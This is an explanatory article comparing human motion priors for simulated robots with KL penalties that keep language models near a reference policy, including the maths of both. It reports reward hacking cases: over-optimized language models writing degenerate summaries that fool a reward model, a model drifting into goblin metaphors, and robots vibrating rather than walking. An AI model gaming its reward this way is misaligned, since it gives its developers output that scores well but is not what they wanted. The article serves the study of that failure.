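# Human motion priors in simulated locomotion compared with KL penalties toward a reference policy in language models

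## What do the two methods try to prevent?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The score is usually an imperfect measure of what the designers want, and a system that trains hard on it tends to raise it in ways nobody intended. Human motion priors and KL penalties both try to prevent this. Roboticists and animators use motion priors to make simulated bodies move like the people or animals in a set of recordings. Developers of language models use KL penalties to keep a model's text close to what an earlier version of the same model would write.

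A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, or *state*. Here the policy is a neural network. For a four-legged robot, the state includes the joint angles, the joint speeds and the tilt of the body. An action is a set of target angles for the joints, and the network may choose a new one 30 times a second. For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A *reward* is a numerical rating of the result, given either after each action or once at the end. Training adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more probable.

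### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Nobody has a formula for walking well or writing a good summary, so designers train on a *proxy reward*. This score only approximates the *true reward*, which is what they actually want but usually cannot measure during training. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers or ignores the true reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a stricter definition of reward hacking that depends on a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind when they chose the score. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. For example, in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers,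 average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two correlate under normal human driving. But autonomous cars trained on average speed learn to block the on-ramps, which raises average speed by keeping the highway clear while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

### A robot that vibrates instead of walking

Legged robots now mostly learn in a physics simulator, a program that models the body and the ground and computes, in small time steps, how torques, gravity and contact forces move the body. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the policy outputs target joint positions, a motor controller converts them into torques, and the simulator returns the next state and the reward.

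Simulated physics is approximate, especially where feet meet the ground. Google DeepMind's *Overview* of MuJoCo, a free physics engine, explains that contacts are soft by design, so some gradual slip is normal, and that users trade speed against stability when they choose the time step. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), slight inaccuracies in contact stiffness, friction or terrain shape can change the forces on the feet enough to destabilize a gait that worked in simulation.

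In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues trained a simulated robot dog in Isaac Gym to follow commands for speed and turning rate. The task reward had one term for matching the commanded velocity and one for matching the commanded turning rate, and neither depended on how the legs moved. A policy trained on this reward alone learned to move by vibrating its legs at high speed against the ground. It followed the commanded speeds closely but used several times as much energy as a normal gait, and the team considered the motion too violent to try on the real robot. They also describe flailing limbs as a common result of rewarding only forward speed.

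Two separate faults contributed to this. The speed measurement was accurate, but the reward left out things the designers cared about, such as smoothness, energy use and motor wear. The simulator also modeled contacts inaccurately, so hammering the floor moved the body in a way that it probably would not on real ground.

### Summaries that score well and read badly

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it written by people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting base model as generally not yet suited to specific applications. Given an instruction, a base model tends to continue it as if it were any other text. The model then learns to imitate example answers in *supervised fine-tuning*, which corrects this tendency, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).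 Reinforcement learning follows. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), it reshapes attempts that the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that the model never makes.

The reward in this last stage can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate network called the *reward model* learns to predict which they would prefer, and the policy trains on its score. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for code. Developers of reasoning models and agents often skip the preference stage and train directly on such checks. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical reason: every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check, so no reward model was needed, and its noise might have dominated training. Checks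 are still proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on the final answer ignores how the model got there, so it can reward lucky guesses and made-up reasoning.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. To test how far they could trust their reward model, they also optimized some policies much more heavily against an early version of it. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, one such policy wrote a summary that opened "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended in a profane plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an unhelpful roommate followed almost the same template. The summaries still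 conveyed the rough gist of each post, as the team notes, but under this much optimization the reward model's scores had become anti-correlated with human preferences.

Unlike the robot's speedometer, the reward model was unreliable here. It had been trained on a limited set of comparisons between fairly ordinary summaries, so it had little basis for scoring text like this.

Most failures in language models are harder to spot than the gymnastics summary. Wang and colleagues observe that a failing model learns to look good under evaluation and rarely seems to collapse completely at the task. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild, well-documented case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited,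 the reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, but the habit also grew in answers without the personality. No evaluation score had dropped. Users and employees noticed the habit because they read the answers, and OpenAI found the cause some months later.

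This counts as reward hacking under the looser definition, because training rewarded something nobody had asked for. It may not count under the stricter one, since a stray mention of a goblin hardly makes an answer worse than the base policy's.

When a constraint on a simulated body fails, the failure is usually visible on screen, but a language model's text may stay fluent and plausible even after its constraint fails. It is therefore unclear how much we can infer about language models from the visible successes in locomotion.

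### Staying near reference behavior

One remedy is to add terms to the reward. Escontrela and colleagues compared their method with a reward that had 13 hand-written style terms, most of which penalized bad behavior that a simpler reward had not prevented. Adding such terms takes a lot of tuning and addresses only the failures that somebody has thought of.

An *anchor* works differently. The term covers any part of training that keeps a policy near a chosen body of reference behavior. Both fields use one, and the general shape is the same:

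$$\text{maximize}\quad \text{proxy reward} \;-\; \text{weight} \times \text{departure from reference behavior}$$

Locomotion researchers often reward resemblance to human motion instead of penalizing departure from it, but the trade-off is similar. Designers chose the proxy score because it tracked their goal across ordinary behavior, so the score remains meaningful when a policy stays close to that behavior. Stiennon and colleagues say that one purpose of their KL penalty is to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training. A policy held exactly at the reference cannot improve on it, so the bonus or penalty must be weak enough to let the policy depart somewhat.

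The reference behavior takes a different form in each field. For simulated bodies it is usually *motion capture*. Cameras or sensors record the positions of points on a moving person or animal many times a second, and software works out joint angles and speeds from them. The recordings don't include the muscle forces that moved the body. The robot dog's data came from a German Shepherd and lasted 4.5 seconds. Because a dog and a robot have limbs of different lengths, engineers first have to *retarget* the motion by finding the robot joint angles that best reproduce the recorded pose. An anchor based on such data is called a *motion prior*.

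For language models, the reference is normally another model, called the *reference policy*. It is a frozen copy of the network, usually from just before reinforcement learning began. Its link to human behavior is less direct than a recording's, since it comes through the human-written text and example answers it was trained on. Its advantage over a recording is that it assigns a probability to any text.

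### KL divergence

Those probabilities make it possible to measure departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. The unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

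Suppose a walker can step left or right. The reference gives each action probability 0.5, while the trained policy gives left 0.9 and right 0.1. With the policy first,

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161\approx 0.37\ \text{nats}.$$

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number:

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx -0.294+0.805\approx 0.51\ \text{nats}.$$

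The gap is even larger if the policy always steps left. The KL with the policy first is then only $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the KL with the reference first is infinite, because the reference still steps right half the time and the policy never does. So the order determines which kind of departure is penalized more heavily. The standard penalty in RLHF puts the policy first and subtracts a multiple of the KL from the reward, so the policy loses a lot of reward for writing things the reference would almost never write, and fairly little for no longer writing things the reference often would.

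The KL over a whole text is the sum of each token's average contribution. Stiennon and colleagues' gymnastics summary came from a policy with a KL of about 250 nats from its supervised starting point, on summaries of roughly 50 tokens. That is around 5 nats per token, which means the policy typically gave each token it wrote more than a hundred times the probability that the supervised model did.

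### Action distributions and occupancy measures

A method can compare policies by their action distributions or their occupancy measures. An *action distribution* is the probability a policy gives to each possible next action in a given state. An *occupancy measure* is how often a policy visits each state, or each state-action pair, over time. Two policies can have similar action distributions but very different occupancy measures.

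Suppose a walker on a straight path drifts one centimeter to the left or right with every stride. The reference policy drifts each way with probability 0.5, and the trained policy drifts left with probability 0.55. Their action distributions differ by only about 0.005 nats per stride. After 1,000 strides, the reference walker is typically within about 30 centimeters of the center line, while the trained walker is on average a meter to the left of it. If the path is narrow, the reference walker is still on it, but the trained walker has spent much of the trip off it.

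Laidlaw and colleagues define the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,p_t(s,a),$$

where $s$ is a state, $a$ an action, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The term $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values add up to 1. The policy's normalized expected reward is then the sum of $\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$ over all states and actions, for any reward function $R$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same proxy reward and also the same true reward, even though nobody can compute the latter.

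Small differences in action also add up in their simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less of it than the base policy would. The two policies' action distributions are similar at any single moment, but over time the simulated patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

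## How does motion-capture data constrain a simulated body?

Motion-capture recordings contain no motor commands, so engineers can't compare a policy's action distribution with a dog's or a person's. Instead, they can reward the policy for copying a clip or for producing motion that a second network classifies as recorded. They can also turn the recordings into a fixed low-level controller that the policy has to work through, or penalize the policy for departing from a default way of moving.

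These methods differ in how strictly they constrain a policy. If the constraint is one term in the reward, the policy can still move unnaturally when doing so gains more task reward than it loses on the constraint term. A constraint built into the controller stays the same whatever the task reward, although a policy may still find ways to move unnaturally despite it.

### Copying a clip pose by pose

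The most direct method is tracking. At every step, the program compares the simulated body's pose with one frame of a motion-capture clip retargeted to that body, and gives a reward that shrinks as the two poses diverge. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (Belli, Modugno and colleagues, 2026) credits DeepMimic, a 2018 system, with showing that reinforcement learning could reproduce recorded skills this way in a physics simulator.

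The program has to know which frame of the clip to compare the simulated body with. DeepMimic and similar systems use a *phase variable*, a number that advances as the clip plays and that the policy receives as an extra input, as *AMP* (Peng, Ma et al., 2021) explains. This works for a single clip, but a dataset of walks, turns and jumps has no common phase, so later systems give the policy the upcoming target poses instead. These systems often need a separate planner to choose a clip that suits the task. Someone also has to write the error formula and decide how many degrees at the knee count as much as a centimeter at the foot, and a formula that works for walking may work badly for a backflip.

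Bohez, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2022), in *Imitate and Repurpose*, used tracking as the first stage in training two robots, a large quadruped called ANYmal and a small humanoid called OP3. Each episode started at a random frame of a random clip and ended early if the following error exceeded 0.3:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{3|\mathcal B|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal B}\lVert p_i-p_i^{\text{ref}}\rVert_1+\frac{1}{|\mathcal J|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal J}\lvert q_j-q_j^{\text{ref}}\rvert$$

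Here $\mathcal B$ is the set of body parts, with positions $p_i$, and $\mathcal J$ is the set of joints, with angles $q_j$. The first term is the average position error along each axis, and the second is the average joint error. Errors of 15 centimeters per axis and 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) per joint would together reach the limit. Ending an episode cuts off all later reward, so the limit is much harder for other rewards to outweigh than the graded reward that applies within it.

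A single policy learned to follow about 2.5 hours of dog motion, including mirrored copies. On the real ANYmal robot, it stayed within 0.23 meters of the recorded path over 30 meters. This stage had no separate task that could conflict with following the recorded motion. If designers add a task reward to the tracking reward in a weighted sum, the policy trades one off against the other.

A tracking policy chooses its own motor commands and can correct for pushes and slips, but it has little other freedom. Escontrela and colleagues rejected tracking for their robot dog partly for this reason. A robot that follows steering commands needs to move in ways its clips don't show, and it loses tracking reward whenever it does.

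### Adversarial motion priors

Peng and colleagues wanted characters to move in the general style of a set of recordings without following any particular one. Their method, *adversarial motion priors* (AMP), replaces the pose error with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell recorded motion from the character's own. AMP adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, an older technique in which the discriminator classifies state-action pairs. Because recordings contain no actions, AMP's discriminator classifies pairs of successive states, a thirtieth of a second apart.

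The program first reduces each state $s$ to features $\Phi(s)$. These are the speed and rotation rate of the pelvis, the angle and speed of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the pelvis. They don't include the task or the character's location in the world, so the same discriminator design can be used for many tasks.

The discriminator $D$ learns to give recorded pairs a score of 1 and the character's pairs a score of −1. It does so by minimizing

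$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(D-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[(D+1)^2\big]+\frac{w^{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\lVert\nabla D\rVert^2\big],$$

where $D$ is short for $D(\Phi(s),\Phi(s'))$ and $s'$ is the state after $s$. The last term is a *gradient penalty*, which keeps the score from changing steeply around recorded motion. Without it, the score can go on rising in some direction even where the motion is already realistic, so the policy overshoots and training oscillates. Peng and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 10 and found it crucial for stable training.

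The *style reward* then converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r^S=\max\big[0,\;1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

A perfect discriminator, trained on equal numbers of recorded pairs and policy pairs, minimizes its squared error by outputting $D=2\rho-1$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of a given kind of pair that comes from the recordings. Substituting this gives a style reward of $r^S=1-(1-\rho)^2$. The style reward is 0 for a movement that the recordings never contain, 0.75 for one that the policy makes exactly as often as the recordings contain it, and only 0.19 for one that the policy makes nine times as often. In principle, then, a policy also loses style reward by overusing a movement that is natural in itself, though real discriminators only approximate this result.

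The total reward at each step is a weighted sum of the task reward $r^G$ and the style reward:

$$r=w^G r^G+w^S r^S$$

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The character acts under the current policy, and the program records the states and the task rewards.
2. The discriminator scores each pair of successive states, and the program adds the style reward to the task reward.
3. The program stores the pairs in a buffer that also holds pairs from earlier rounds, which keeps the discriminator from fitting only the policy's latest habits.
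4. It updates the discriminator on equal batches from the recordings and the buffer.
5. It updates the policy to raise the total reward.

Peng and colleagues needed 100 million to 300 million steps of experience per policy, or roughly 40 to 115 days of simulated movement.

A large enough gain in task reward can outweigh a loss of style reward, and the weights determine how large that gain must be. Peng and colleagues used 0.5 for both in every task, while Escontrela and colleagues used 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task. With equal weights and a task reward that also runs from 0 to 1, a policy that matches the recordings perfectly gets 0.375 per step from the style term. Giving all of that up would increase the total reward only if the task reward rose by more than 0.75, which is most of its range. But the style reward can never fall below zero, which limits how much a policy can lose by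 moving unnaturally. If the task reward had no ceiling, as with raw forward speed, a fast enough exploit would outweigh any loss of style reward.

Within these limits, the policy decides which movements to use and when. Escontrela and colleagues' robot dog paced at a commanded speed of 0.8 meters per second and trotted at 1.7, without being told which gait to use at each speed. A humanoid in Peng and colleagues' tests learned to walk up to a target and punch it without a planner to switch between clips. A window of two states also leaves longer patterns unchecked, so a character could chain together transitions that each look natural into a sequence that no person would perform.

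### Frozen skill decoders

AMP trains the policy to match the motion data and perform the task at the same time, so the two goals compete throughout training. A *latent skill decoder* avoids this by using the data before task training begins. Engineers first train a network to reproduce recorded motion and then freeze part of it. After that, the task policy can move the body only by sending signals to the frozen part.

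Bohez and colleagues based their version on an earlier design called neural probabilistic motor primitives. Their tracking policy consists of an *encoder* and a *decoder*. The encoder compresses the next five frames of the clip into a short list of numbers, the *code*. The decoder receives the code and the robot's sensor readings and outputs target joint angles. The two learn together to track the clips. The team then fixes the decoder's weights and replaces the encoder with a new policy, which receives a task, such as a commanded walking speed, and outputs codes.

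The body's motion is compared with the recordings only before task training, and the decoder's weights hold the result. Task reward can't outweigh this constraint as it could a penalty, because no reward changes those weights. If no latent code makes the decoder vibrate the legs, the policy can't vibrate them, even if doing so would make the body much faster.

A new policy can send the decoder codes, or sequences of codes, that the encoder never produced and the decoder never learned to handle. Peng and colleagues raise this objection to decoders in general, and argue that no part of the objective evaluates the resulting motion. Bohez and colleagues partly guard against the problem by clipping the average code to the range that the encoder used during imitation.

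Bae, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Physics-based Character Control with Hybrid Latent Representation*, ran into the problem in practice. They examined decoders of the type used in PULSE, a system for simulated humanoids. In PULSE, a network proposes a default code from the current state of the body, and the task policy adds a correction:

$$z=\mu(s)+u$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the default and $u$ is the correction, which the formula does not bound. The team found that such a policy easily drifts into unnatural motion when the task reward ignores movement quality, for example when it depends only on reaching a location. Rewards of this kind are the reason a motion prior is needed, so the finding is important for judging how much protection a frozen decoder offers.

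One response is to restrict the policy to a fixed set of codes, called a *codebook*, but jumping from one code to another makes the body jitter. Bae and colleagues combined the two designs. Their decoder receives a smooth default code, which depends on the body's state, plus a correction that the policy picks from a codebook.

Belli and colleagues applied this hybrid design to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained an expert policy to track 27 clips of walking, running, sprinting, jumping, and falling and getting up. A second network learned to copy the expert, and its average error in body position was almost the same (62.2 millimeters, against 62.4 for the expert). They then froze the default-code network, the decoder and the eight codebooks, which have 1,024 entries each. The task policy picks one entry from each codebook fifty times a second, and the program adds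 the eight entries together. This limits the policy to a finite set of about $10^{24}$ combinations.

The team switched off each part in turn to see what it contributed. With the codebooks off, the robot kept its balance and stood, walked or ran in short bursts, without any goal. It fell within a few steps when the default code was off. Most of the skill learned from the human recordings therefore seems to be in the default code, and the codebooks steer it.

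They also trained policies that could use only some of the codebooks, and commanded each robot to run at 3 meters per second. With one codebook, the robot stood still. With two, it barely moved, and it never got much above 0.4 meters per second at any of the reported commands. With three, it reached 2.88 meters per second. Further codebooks hardly changed the speed but made the running look more natural. All these policies were trained with the same reward for matching the commanded speed. The slow ones apparently had no codes that would make the robot run fast, and increasing the reward could not have added any.

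A second version of the decoder, trained with a different method of passing learning signals back through the codebooks, copied the expert's actions about as accurately as the first. But the policy that used it to follow speed commands fell in 10.2% of trials, compared with 2.1% for the policy that used the first version. Copying accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how a decoder will behave when a new policy chooses the codes.

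A decoder still leaves the policy considerable freedom to combine skills. Bohez and colleagues' clips mostly showed walking and turning, but with the decoders frozen, both robots learned to dribble a ball to a moving target in simulation. ANYmal also did so in reality, using its front and hind legs to control the ball.

### KL penalties toward a behavior prior

Another approach looks much more like the penalty in language models. A *behavior prior* is a probability distribution over actions that stands for default behavior, and the policy loses reward for departing from it. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to maximize

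$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,x_t^{D})\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the prior and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The policy receives all the information $x_t$, and the prior receives only part of it, $x_t^D$. The penalty compares their action distributions at each step, with the policy as the first argument.

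For a fixed prior and $\alpha=1$, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\,|\,x)=\pi_0(a\,|\,x^D)\,\exp\big(Q^*(x,a)-V^*(x)\big)$$

$Q^*$ is the expected reward after action $a$, minus later penalties, and $V^*$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore starts from the prior's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the action's $Q^*$. If the prior makes one action a thousand times less likely than another, the rare action must be worth about 6.9 more units of reward ($\ln 1000$) when $\alpha = 1$ before the policy takes both equally often. This required advantage grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

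Task reward can therefore override the prior for any action with nonzero probability under it, but rarer actions require more reward. An action with zero probability under the prior stays at zero regardless of reward. However, Tirumala and colleagues' basic priors are bell curves over joint commands, which never reach exactly zero, so the constraint is soft in practice.

#### Why the prior must not know the task

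In these experiments, the prior learns to imitate the policy by minimizing the same KL divergence while the policy trains on a family of tasks. If the prior had all the policy's information, it could copy the policy exactly. The penalty would then drop to zero and no longer constrain the policy.

Tirumala and colleagues prevent this by hiding some information from the prior, typically the goal. The prior can then at best average the policy's behavior over all the goals that fit what the body has done so far. It can still predict how a walker swings its leg without information about where the target is. The penalty therefore falls mainly on behavior that depends on the hidden information, so it is small for walking and larger for turning toward a particular target.

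The team tested this on a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom that had to reach a series of targets. Its prior received readings from the body, such as joint positions and speeds, but not the target's location. The KL divergence between policy and prior stayed low while the humanoid walked toward a target, spiked when a new target made it change direction, and fell again as the humanoid settled into its new course. When the prior controlled the body by itself, the humanoid moved forward in various directions with occasional sharp turns. Training with a prior improved learning on this task and on the two others in the same comparison. In the tasks that involved only locomotion, priors limited to body readings tended to do best.

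A four-legged "ant" that had to push a box to one target and then walk to another learned fastest with a different kind of prior, one that received the box's location but not the targets'. Most policies learned to walk to the second target but never found the reward for moving the box. This prior probably helped because its default behavior included pushing boxes.

The default behavior in these experiments came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, not from recordings of humans or animals, so a prior would have preserved any strange way of moving that those policies had picked up. The experiments measured how fast policies learned and how much reward they obtained, and most of the rewards were bonuses for completing a task. The experiments are good evidence that a behavior prior helps a policy find rewards, but they don't test whether it prevents reward hacking.

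Gehring, Gopinath and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Demonstrations with Latent Space Priors*, started from 20 minutes of motion data from people walking, turning, running and jumping. They trained a sequence model to predict the next code in a recorded movement, much as a language model predicts the next token. One of their methods penalized the task policy for diverging from these predictions. But they reduced the penalty's weight to zero during training, so by the end the human data constrained the policy only through the frozen low-level controller. They wanted faster learning and higher final performance on tasks with rare rewards. They mention that it may be worth keeping the penalty throughout training, for instance to avoid destructive actions.

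#### Moving the penalty from actions to codes

A bell curve makes a poor prior when there are two sensible defaults. Suppose half of all goals call for a step to the left and half for a step to the right. A single bell curve that covers both has its peak in the middle, where no goal ever calls for a step. Tirumala and colleagues get around this by giving both the policy and the prior a decoder and comparing their codes. The KL divergence between the actions can't exceed the sum of two parts:

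$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{actions})\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{codes})+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{decoder outputs})\big]$$

If the policy and the prior share one decoder, the second part is zero, so the penalty depends only on the choice of code. On a task with one box and one target, the average divergence between policy and prior was 2.64 nats with codes and 11.35 with a plain Gaussian over actions.

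Sharing a frozen decoder also turns the soft constraint into a hard one at the level of individual movements. The team showed this drawback with an ant that had learned to walk and then had to jump over gaps of varying width. Its walking skills were enough only for the small gaps. Policies that could adjust their own copy of the decoder learned to jump gaps of every width and ended up with more reward than policies that had to use the shared one.

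Bohez and colleagues used a penalty on codes together with a decoder trained on real motion capture. Their prior is surprisingly simple:

$$p(z_t\,|\,z_{t-1})=\mathcal N\big(0.95\,z_{t-1},\;(1-0.95^2)\,I\big)$$

Under this prior, each new code is 95% of the previous one plus random noise. At ANYmal's 50 steps a second, the correlation between codes falls by half in about a quarter of a second. The formula contains no motion data and only favors codes that change slowly. The dog's way of moving is in the decoder, which was trained under the same penalty and so learned to turn slowly changing codes into dog-like movement. When the team fed the decoder random codes from this prior, the simulated ANYmal kept its balance and wandered about, but it eventually sat down and couldn't get up.

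The reward for the walking task depended only on matching the commanded velocity. The KL coefficient $\beta$ controlled how far this reward could pull the codes away from the prior. With a higher $\beta$, the robot moved more smoothly, stayed closer to the recorded style and used less energy, but it responded more slowly to commands. When $\beta$ was too high, it ignored them. The team used 0.3 during imitation and settled on 0.01 for task training. Decoders trained with little or no penalty during imitation generally worked poorly on new tasks.

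Policies trained on the same velocity reward without a decoder or any other constraint moved erratically and unsafely. This is the closest to a test of reward hacking among the experiments with KL penalties described here. But it removed the decoder and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects. The results for different values of $\beta$ suggest that the penalty accounted for at least some of the smoothness.

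### Letting the prior take over

*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) introduces SCAMPER, a system for a virtual rat that builds on PULSE but uses its prior differently. The default code in PULSE tends to keep the body doing what it is already doing. If the program samples codes at random around that default, the body usually settles into one kind of behavior, which is a problem when the reward is far away and the policy has to explore.

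This happens because PULSE trains the encoder and the prior together, and the KL term between them also pushes the encoder to put less information about the target motion into its codes. SCAMPER keeps this first prior, then freezes the encoder and trains a second prior to match the encoder as closely as possible. The second prior's divergence from the encoder is 5.88 nats, compared with 14.35 for the first.

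The task policy then switches between two modes. In the first, it adds a correction to the first prior's default code, as in PULSE. In the second, the decoder temporarily acts on random codes from the second prior instead. The team calls this second distribution a behavior prior, but here it is a source of exploration. The formula for the task policy's codes doesn't include it as a penalty or limit the size of the corrections.

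The recordings covered one hour of a rat moving freely in a circular arena. On a task that rewarded only matching a target speed, a policy trained from scratch reached the right speeds with a very unnatural gait. Averaged over 18 measures of gait, its trot differed from that of real rats by 11 standard deviations, while SCAMPER's differed by 1.2. The recordings contained no trotting or galloping, so the corrections had produced new gaits that still resembled a real rat's. These gaits came from controlling the first prior. The switch helped in a foraging task with treats far from the starting point, where the complete system kept finding treats and a version with only the first prior did not.

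## How does a KL penalty constrain a language model?

A KL penalty is simpler to set up than most motion priors. The training program can compare the policy's probabilities with the reference's directly, so it needs no discriminator or decoder. For prompts $x$ and responses $y$, training maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

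Here $r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference policy, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, the reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### The penalty on each token

Nobody can add up the KL divergence over all possible responses, so the program estimates it from the responses that the policy samples. Each sampled response gets the modified reward

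$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}$$

Each token has its own small penalty, while the proxy reward usually arrives once, at the end. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy writes a token to which it assigns probability 0.5 and the reference assigns 0.05. That token reduces the reward by $0.1\times\ln 10$, or about 0.23. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference adds a small bonus, but the average penalty over the policy's own samples is never negative.

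*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the two most common training algorithms apply the KL penalty in different places. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) implementations traditionally subtract it from the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, usually adds it to the training loss.

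### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r-\beta\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

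The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Zhang (2026) calls this solution classical in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Tirumala and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a behavior prior has the same form.

The best policy also has a token-by-token form. It multiplies the reference probability of each next token by

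$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\,|\,x,y_{\le t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\,|\,x,y_{<t}\big]},$$

where both averages run over the ways in which the reference might finish the text. Because the reward sits in an exponent, a small chance of a very high-scoring ending can count for more than a large chance of a fairly good one. Some algorithms scale each token by its *advantage* instead, which is the expected reward after the token minus the expected reward before it. As Zhang points out, that generally leads to a different policy.

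A finite training run may stop well short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a small model and an automatic score for positive sentiment. They estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After training on 2 million continuations, the policy's reward was still clearly below the optimum at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap.

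### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference policy can answer a question in three ways. It gives a good answer with probability 0.60, a mediocre one with probability 0.399, and an exploit, which is worthless but fools the reward model, with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 0.5 and 3. The best policy then depends on $\beta$ as follows:

| $\beta$ | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | KL from reference (nats) |
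|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 70.6% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 74.9% | 18.3% | 6.8% | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 41.1% | 5.2% | 53.8% | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 0.1% | 97.2% | 6.6 |

With a strong penalty, training makes good answers more common, roughly as the designers wanted. As the penalty weakens, the exploit overtakes the good answer when $0.001\,e^{3/\beta}=0.60\,e^{1/\beta}$, or $\beta=2/\ln 600$, about 0.31. The exploit goes abruptly from a rare fault at $\beta=0.5$ to nearly every answer at $\beta=0.2$.

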